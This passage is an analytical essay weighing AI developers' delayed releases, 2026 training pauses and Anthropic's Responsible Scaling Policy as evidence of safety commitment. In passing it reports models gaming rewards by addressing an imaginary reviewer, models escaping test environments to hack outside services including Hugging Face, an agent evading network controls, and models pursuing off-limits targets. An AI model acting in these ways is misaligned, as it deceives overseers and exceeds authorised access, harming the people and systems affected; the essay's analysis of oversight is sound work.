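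A critic of her conduct can make a good case without that link. Readers give a director's criticism extra weight because they assume she has seen confidential information, even when she relies on published sources. Regulators and competitors could quote her against OpenAI during an investigation, and employees could reasonably infer that the board had lost confidence in the company. Unlike outside researchers, she could raise her concerns in the boardroom. She could also have avoided the problem easily. Imbrie and Daniels could have written the case study under their own names, or all three could have chosen other companies, since the framework for government signals didn't depend on Claude. At the very least, she could have sent her fellow directors a draft. If she believed that OpenAI was failing and that she couldn't change it from inside, she could have resigned and then written whatever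 she liked.

Toner's defenders can argue that her duty was to a charity whose purpose was the safe development of AGI, whoever develops it. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to AGI first. On that view, neither praising Anthropic's restraint nor discussing a merger with it is disloyal in itself, though a merger might still have been a terrible idea. OpenAI knew when it appointed Toner, a working policy researcher, that such people publish. The case study drew on published documents, credited OpenAI for its system card and criticised Anthropic's communication. Unlike Guth at Loft, Toner took nothing that belonged to her company. Resigning would have removed one of the few directors with no stake in OpenAI, just when she thought oversight was failing.

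The second case is stronger on duty and the first on judgement. It's hard to see how a mild, public and mostly accurate comparison breached her duty to a charity with that mission. But a charity also needs its directors to trust each other, and she could have predicted that a chief executive would object to learning of a colleague's criticism after publication. She should probably have warned the board and left the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic to her co-authors, which would hardly have weakened the brief. Sutskever's reaction supports the criticism of her judgement, because he shared her distrust of Altman and still thought the article was a strange thing for her to do.

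Toner had a more serious but less noticed conflict of interest on 16 November, when she voted on whether to dismiss Altman while he was trying to remove her from the board. She had a personal interest in the outcome, although her seat was unpaid. If she had recused herself, only three of the six directors would have voted to dismiss him, and he would have kept his job. But a rule requiring her recusal would let any chief executive disqualify a critical director by first trying to remove her. Altman had a similar conflict, since he was trying to change the membership of the board that supervised him. A full independent inquiry before the vote would have dealt with both conflicts better than her recusal. The directors didn't commission one, perhaps because they feared, as Sutskever did, that Altman would find out and stop it.

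## Delayed releases and paused training, 2019 to 2026

Anthropic's delay of Claude, which CSET praised in 2023, was one of several. OpenAI held back a language model in 2019, and in 2026 both companies withheld finished models from the public and stopped parts of their training. How much each delay reveals about a firm's commitment to safety depends on what the firm lost and gained, whether outsiders could see the delay, and whether an accident or a rule left the firm little choice.

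### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text fluently for several paragraphs. The company said it would not release the full version for the time being, because people could use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a small version instead, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI called this a staged release.

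OpenAI sold no products until 2020, so the nine-month delay cost it almost no revenue. But it lost standing with researchers, many of whom accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, still treats GPT-2 as the start of a habit of advertising AI by sounding afraid of it, and points out that Dario Amodei led the team that built the model. The announcement certainly brought OpenAI attention. A month later, the company set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The staged release may have had nothing to do with that investment, but a company looking for investors would probably have welcomed headlines about a model too dangerous to publish.

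OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019 was some evidence of a commitment to safety, because anyone could check which versions were available for download, no incident or rule required the delay, and few customers or regulators were rewarding caution at the time. But the delay gave limited protection, since OpenAI had published its method and two graduate students built a model of similar size that August. OpenAI also withheld the files of its next model, GPT-3, but by then it was selling access, so withholding them was good business and a firm with no commitment to safety would have done the same.

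### Claude in 2022

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

How much Anthropic gave up by delaying Claude depends on how ready Claude was. In April 2022 Anthropic published research on a chat assistant that paid testers had already talked to at length, so the basic technology worked more than seven months before ChatGPT appeared. But Anthropic was then a research company about a year old, with no public service or sales business. ChatGPT's release on 30 November removed the stated reason for waiting, yet Anthropic took another three and a half months to launch Claude, while a few partners tested it. This suggests that Claude was some way from being a finished product in 2022, although Anthropic may also have chosen not to hurry.

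The sacrifice also looks larger now than it did at the time. In mid-2022 nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, and OpenAI itself expected little from ChatGPT. An act is evidence of a firm's intentions only to the extent that the firm expected to lose something by it, and Anthropic may have expected to lose very little. The public couldn't see the delay while it lasted, either. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about not speeding up the field, but much weaker evidence than ChatGPT's later sales would suggest.

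### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026 Anthropic had a large business, so holding back a model meant giving up significant revenue. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. It gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software first. Tech Trenches says an unauthorised group gained access to the model the same day, which made the restriction less useful without reducing the revenue Anthropic gave up.

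In October Amodei wrote on X, in a post quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". February is slightly too early a starting date, because the company was still training the model then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of work that month because the model had begun to game its rewards, writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty.

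Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety at OpenAI before she became the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, suspected that withholding the model was marketing. The institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her complaint that Anthropic gave neither a comparison with existing security tools nor a false-alarm rate. She added that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing independent experts from checking the company's claims. Another commentator quoted in the piece thought the claims were substantial and saw no security theatre.

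Khlaaf is right that a company can gain from describing a product as dangerously powerful when nobody can test it. But the skill that makes a model dangerous to computer systems is largely the skill that programmers pay for. So the sacrifice Anthropic made by not selling Mythos was mostly real if the danger was real, and overstated if Anthropic overstated what the model could do.

Public figures allow a rough test of whether this delay met the separating condition. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's stock market listing prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. Neither source gives the revenue Mythos would have earned, so every figure below the first row depends on a guess.

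| | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, February to May 2026 | $10.9 billion | $10.9 billion | Four sixths of the reported half-year figure |
| Extra sales with Mythos on general release | $1.1 billion | $3.3 billion | Guess: 10 or 30 per cent more revenue |
| Third-quarter sales lost through a shorter lead | None | $1.7 billion | Guess: up to 10 per cent of the reported figure |
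| Profit forgone | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Guess: half of each extra dollar is profit |

An uncommitted firm would have held Mythos back only if it expected to gain more elsewhere than the estimated loss. Anthropic offered $81 billion of shares in its November listing, according to Tech Trenches. A share price between 0.7 and 3 per cent higher would have made up the loss. Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June, so its managers could already have expected such a sale in the spring. An uncommitted firm would also have wanted to avoid lawsuits and new regulation after a cyberattack carried out with its model. If Anthropic's chips were already fully in use, selling Mythos would have displaced other sales, which makes the loss from holding it back smaller.

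There is some evidence that investors did not pay a premium for caution. Anthropic's prospectus listed its safety measures among the risks, because they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Mowshowitz thought the document played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A company that believed such sacrifices would raise its share price would have advertised them to investors. So the delay probably cost Anthropic money that an uncommitted firm would have preferred to keep, but the sum is too small relative to the company's value to be strong evidence of commitment by itself.

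### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, after assessing it as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard hacking exercises with tempting but off-limits targets nearby. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended.

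Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The successor had done worse in internal tests, where it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

Outsiders have no good way to estimate the loss. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and stayed on sale, so OpenAI gave up only the difference in revenue between two similar products, not all the revenue of a flagship model. The news came out through the press, which is slight evidence that OpenAI was not seeking publicity, though companies sometimes leak flattering stories. The more serious doubt is that many firms with no commitment to safety would have shelved such a model to protect their sales. Customers who let an AI agent work inside their computer systems do not want one that goes outside its instructions, especially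 after the events of that summer.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked four unnamed services and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar events. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems from a test environment that a third party had misconfigured. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

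Most of it was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. An RL environment consists of the tasks and their scoring. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text.

| Company and date of disclosure | What it stopped | Duration and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; ended |
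| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned RL run | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | No end date given |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Both resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; most RL had resumed by 31 August |
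| Anthropic, 31 August | Changes to its RL environments, from April | About a month; ended |
| Anthropic, 26 October and 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, planned from November to January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays" in research to the new security work. The only figure OpenAI gave was an estimate that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it monitors. This installment cost may matter more in the long run than the two lost weeks. Smaller training runs and tests continued throughout.

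OpenAI had limited freedom to do otherwise. It had just suffered an embarrassing breach, and on 7 August it said that Astra might reach the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in 2023, then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI deserves some credit for making this commitment three years earlier and keeping it when doing so was inconvenient. But it also judged when the safeguards were good enough, and it decided that they were by 1 September, less than four weeks after its warning.

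Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had said on 14 August that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped its riskier RL environments for several weeks that summer. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic had paused part of its training and not all work on its best models. Still, anyone who compared the companies' mid-August announcements would have overestimated the difference between them.

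Anthropic's measures in the spring are better evidence of commitment to safety than those in the summer, because no public incident forced them. Its staff were producing RL environments faster than they could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April Anthropic froze its environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, and let those back in only after repairs. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

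A firm with no commitment to safety would have done some of this too. A model that learns to cheat on its tasks is a worse product, and a thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) would have Anthropic's most valuable asset. The engineers and the missing features are harder to explain as ordinary business decisions, at least on that scale. However, Anthropic is the only source for this account and gave it months later, when it had reason to show that it had been careful before the July incidents.

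OpenAI's September pause was broader than its August one. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got past network controls on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other work involving tools on its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Since AI agents do nearly everything through tools, this may have been the most expensive pause of the year. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in added safeguards.

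It is unclear whether that pause has ended. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn. That would fit a pause that ended in early November, but it is one reader's impression.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the closest of these cases to a pure sacrifice, if the company's account is right. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights before pretraining began. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called a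 six-week delay "very substantial" because the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this. Tech Trenches pointed out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a false announcement would be so egregious that an employee would expose it.

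Stronger evidence for the delay comes from Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the weights. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, which is why even Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, believes that the schedule changed in some way. The motive is harder to establish. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it will rent computing power from SpaceX and expects the last of it to arrive in December. A training run that starts in January could therefore use more chips than one that started in November. No public evidence shows that Anthropic delayed for this reason, but outsiders cannot rule out such an ordinary explanation.

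Tech Trenches also questions the timing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and eleven days later it presented as leadership what it had described to investors as a risk. The shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, but index funds had to buy them the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of the essay's effect. The order of events partly answers the suspicion, because if Anthropic had wanted to use the delay to sell shares, it would have published the essay before the offering.

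Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the field before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment, and it shows little commitment unless somebody outside the company can see which research counts as safety. The embedded evaluators Anthropic had by then admitted might be able to check both the 14 days and the six weeks.

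### The calls to slow down

Late that summer, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic said that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed. Employees risk little by signing such a letter if their managers have signed it too, but may risk their careers if their chief executive opposes it. Because the letter asked for coordination, no company had to give anything up unless its competitors did the same.

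Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a similar appeal on 12 September and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling later ones.

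Amodei wanted developers to admit outside evaluators and democratic countries to coordinate on standards and speed. Those countries' governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe while training continued.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but didn't think its leaders should set the pace. He observed that Anthropic was winning, was preparing to sell shares and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine.

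The suspicion arises because a coordinated slowdown can protect the leading company's position. If a company is three months ahead and every company waits an extra three months, it keeps its lead and has longer to earn money from the best model, whereas waiting six weeks alone would halve its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown enforced by law would also bring fixed costs for testing and evaluators, which a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares can bear more easily than a newcomer. Critics in China made the same complaint about countries. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Alberto nonetheless took Amodei at his word, since a reader can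 find faults in the proposal without doubting Amodei's motives.

However, a sincere leader would make the same conditional offer. One of StanislavKrym's commenters argued that if Amodei thinks AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it first, and 60 per cent when someone else does, then stopping alone makes the world more dangerous, while slowing everyone makes it safer. The argument is valid, but it depends on Anthropic being the safer developer, which is what outsiders are trying to find out. Leaders of other companies probably believe that theirs is the safer one.

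So the offer alone doesn't show whether the leading company is sincere, and its rivals' reactions help only a little. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all supported the September essay. If a slowdown mainly protected the leader, companies that were behind should have objected. But they too may have thought they risked nothing by supporting it, because President Trump had quickly rejected the idea.

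Anthropic's business plan is more informative. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that the company depends on using AI to improve AI, and would lose to its rivals if it failed at that. A law restricting recursive self-improvement would then limit the main source of Anthropic's expected growth. If Anthropic's lead was going to widen as its models helped build better ones, halting that work across the industry would hurt it more than any other developer. This is the best argument that Amodei's proposal was more than positioning, although how much he risked by making it depended on how likely Congress was to act.

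That chance had improved by 30 November, when control in Washington was about to shift. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and rules on the overall pace. The law would make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) partly accepted this claim. In his view, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't do the right thing, and is sometimes forced into decisions by pressures that are hard to see from outside.

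OpenAI published its own statement the same day, saying it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than lose control of it. The statement named no threshold, date or enforcer, so OpenAI gave up nothing by publishing it.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essay. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only when the model posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules, whereas Amodei wrote six weeks later that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. An Anthropic policy lead said two days after the report that the company would revise the language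 on state rules, so the essay may reflect a real change of position. A company that wanted limits on its own speed would ask for them in private as well as in public. Amodei's proposed speed limit did not yet have a bill or a sponsor.

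## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained a promise to stop training, or to hold back finished models, if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The promise never led to a pause, and Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. That November, the company chose to delay its next training run, which the promise might have required. Anthropic published every version of the policy and its staff argued about the withdrawal in public, so outsiders can follow this commitment unusually closely from beginning to end.

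### How the first policy worked

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be much use to a terrorist. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at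 half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic needed the containment measures ready before it trained a model of that level, since someone might steal it. At ASL-3 this meant security that criminal groups were unlikely to defeat, and that states could defeat only at significant expense. The deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. The main one at ASL-3 was that leading experts should be unable to get serious help from the model on any dangerous topic after spending dozens of hours trying on each.

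To avoid passing a threshold without noticing, Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It tried to set the tests to trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that just missed triggering one test would have four times as much effective compute at the next, leaving a safety margin of 1.5 times.

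If a test triggered and the containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume by showing that the test had been too cautious and writing a better one, or by defining the next level and putting its safeguards in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock away the weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic summed this up as a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

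The one exception was an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards did not qualify. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

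Anthropic's board could also vote to amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though the company expected most changes to be incremental. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### A wider exception

Version 2.0, of October 2024, made the exception much easier to use. Williams and Freund quote the new wording, which Anthropic put in a footnote, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then press the US government to act. The old exception had required something like a rogue state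 and an approaching catastrophe, but the new one required only a careless competitor with a comparable model. Williams and Freund conclude that from then on all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

Anthropic loosened smaller requirements as it reached them. In 2024 it admitted in its public log of changes that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It also doubled the interval between tests to six months. In May 2025, days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it dropped the requirement that its security stop sophisticated insiders. In 2023 it had also promised to define ASL-4, including the tests for it, before training an ASL-3 model. By May 2025 it had published thresholds for ASL-4 but no detailed tests, and a spokesperson called the 2023 version of the policy outdated.

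None of these changes was dramatic. Anthropic reported a three-day lapse, so it was evidently checking its compliance with the policy, and it put the ASL-3 protections in place before it had established that Claude Opus 4 needed them. But each change made the policy easier to comply with just when Anthropic would otherwise have had to do more. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

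### Version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) announced the third version on 24 February 2026 as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest. The company no longer promised to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It would keep some of its old commitments whatever its competitors did, and now only recommended the others to the whole industry.

The commitments in the first group are fairly modest. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. If a model could do serious harm by sabotaging the systems it works on, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights, and a "strong argument" that a very capable model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely.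 Anthropic says it will strive to advance these measures but does not promise to adopt them alone.

Under version 2, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. Under version 3, it starts with lighter safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when the cost is comparable.

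Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of document. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why it decided to proceed. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic describes these goals as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. If Anthropic justifies a release partly on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk others already create, its board and the Trust must approve the report. Outside review is mandatory only if both the model could replace or greatly speed up top research teams and Anthropic has cut a lot from the published report.

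Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use, so the withdrawal did not immediately reduce safety. The company has revised the policy several times since.

| Version | In force from | Main change bearing on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are late, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Exception extends to careless competitors |
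| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More detailed thresholds for weapons and for AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No pause commitment; Risk Reports and Roadmap instead |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
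| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Same main sections as version 3.0 |

The statement in version 3.1 made no substantive change, as Anthropic acknowledged, because any company is free to pause. The changes in version 3.2 matter more because they give people without shares in Anthropic some say over who checks its reports. The list of contents in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still begins with industry recommendations, followed by the Roadmap and the Risk Reports.

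### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's main reason for changing its promise was that its competitors would not have stopped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that a halt "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the change was a U-turn. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes these remarks and disputes most of them. In the policy itself, Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

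Anthropic could have made this argument in 2023, but it made the promise anyway. By the time it rewrote the policy, governments had shown less interest in strict regulation than its staff had hoped, and the next thresholds were much closer. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. People inside the company understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so much that it amounted to a pause.

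His second argument is that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means a ruinous pause, the people deciding will be tempted to find that it hasn't. Anthropic's own log gives some idea of the pressure. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, a capability that would have triggered further duties. But it added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

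Any company that assesses its own models will face this temptation. Anthropic could have addressed it by letting an outside party decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, but instead it mostly removed the penalty for crossing. Karnofsky responded that outside review is experimental and high-stakes, and that a suitable reviewer might not be available. Williams and Freund replied that committing to work with such reviewers would encourage people to set up the necessary organisations.

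Karnofsky also thought the idea of a clear danger line had failed. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such uncertain evidence would have given up a great deal without being able to convince anyone else of the danger.

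Karnofsky credited the old policy with one substantial success. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, and made them much harder to trick. This took work from many departments, and the classifiers annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. Karnofsky believed that the company would not have done it without something like the RSP. If he is right, the policy made Anthropic accept a real and continuing burden for safety. He thought the policy worked in this case because the goal was difficult but achievable, whereas the goals for the next level were nowhere near achievable.

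### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The critics mostly object to how Anthropic's staff had described the RSP. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. He said some of them told him Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not keep out state-backed hackers. In 2023, when a commenter complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the commenter could not have read the policy.

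Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thought Anthropic had benefited from the apparent firmness of its commitments, using it to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider compulsory ones. Ruben Bloom of LessWrong saw a pattern of assurances that did not last. In 2022, employees had reassured him that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI. When that assurance lapsed, the RSP became the reason to trust the company, and in his view that reason no longer held either.

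Anthropic's staff gave different answers. Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He agreed that people should now expect less from such policies, because the policies depended on governments turning them into law. Sam Bowman, another researcher there, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by then.

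Karnofsky said that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), an idea he had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to develop in 2023. Their proposal included an escape clause in case competitors rushed ahead. He wished the first RSP had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. He also doubted that many people had relied on it, since he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom and which decisions followed.

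Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, gave the most useful answer. He thought the new policy was better but conceded much of the complaint. He said that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself. He thought the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more for recruitment, but that the RSP had definitely played some role. An employee has little to gain by admitting this about his employer and himself, so his account is better evidence than Habryka's recollections or Karnofsky's doubts.

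Hubinger's distinction is correct but incomplete. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, it followed its own procedure, and it gave up the promise before it had to act on it. But it's hard to accept that this was only an update. Anthropic had written of binding constraints adopted unilaterally and said that rivals' recklessness was no excuse, which told readers more than its current plans. Anyone who joined in early 2024 because of that text had good reason to feel misled by version 3.0. Someone who joined in 2025 had less reason, since the wider exception had been published by then. Even that exception applied only when another developer was at or near the threshold without equivalent safeguards, whereas version 3.0 let Anthropic reach the threshold first.

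The timing makes it worse, because for about a year people inside Anthropic knew that the pause commitment might go, while the public and prospective employees were reading a document that called it a public commitment. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and Thomas said that discussion of something similar was widely accessible to staff a month before that. The change wasn't final until the board approved it shortly before the announcement, but the company could have said that the commitment was under review with little harm to itself.

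Few of the critics thought Anthropic should have paused simply because it had once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, given what the company is trying to do. He still wanted people to hold the company accountable, because promises mean little if breaking them has no consequences.

### What breaking the promise cost, and what keeping it would have cost

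Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what it gained by breaking the promise. Sales rose from about $8.2 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If a pause had merely held sales at the earlier level, the company would have lost nearly $8.7 billion in sales that quarter. Assuming again that half of each extra dollar is profit, it would have lost about $4.3 billion in profit a quarter, or $17 billion over a year-long pause. Karnofsky thought the pause might last for years, and customers would have gone to competitors with newer models long before it ended.

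The penalty is harder to estimate but looks much smaller. Newspapers reported that Anthropic was walking back its safety commitments, and some of its closest observers said they would no longer believe the company. Customers evidently didn't mind, since sales doubled, and investors still bought its shares that November. Anthropic won goodwill in the same week through its dispute with the Pentagon, which may have softened the reaction. It may have lost some recruits, but outsiders can't tell how many.

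A company can also revise a promise of this kind before it has to act on it. Training a model past a threshold without the safeguards would have caused a scandal, but Anthropic never had to risk one, because it could revise the policy while the threshold was still some way off. A company that sees an expensive obligation coming will get out of it early, when the penalty is lowest, so the strength of the pause commitment depended on how hard it was to amend. Karnofsky objected to the idea that Anthropic could revise it at any time, and pointed to the long effort that version 3.0 had taken. But the obstacles were all inside the company, and they delayed the change by a year without preventing it.

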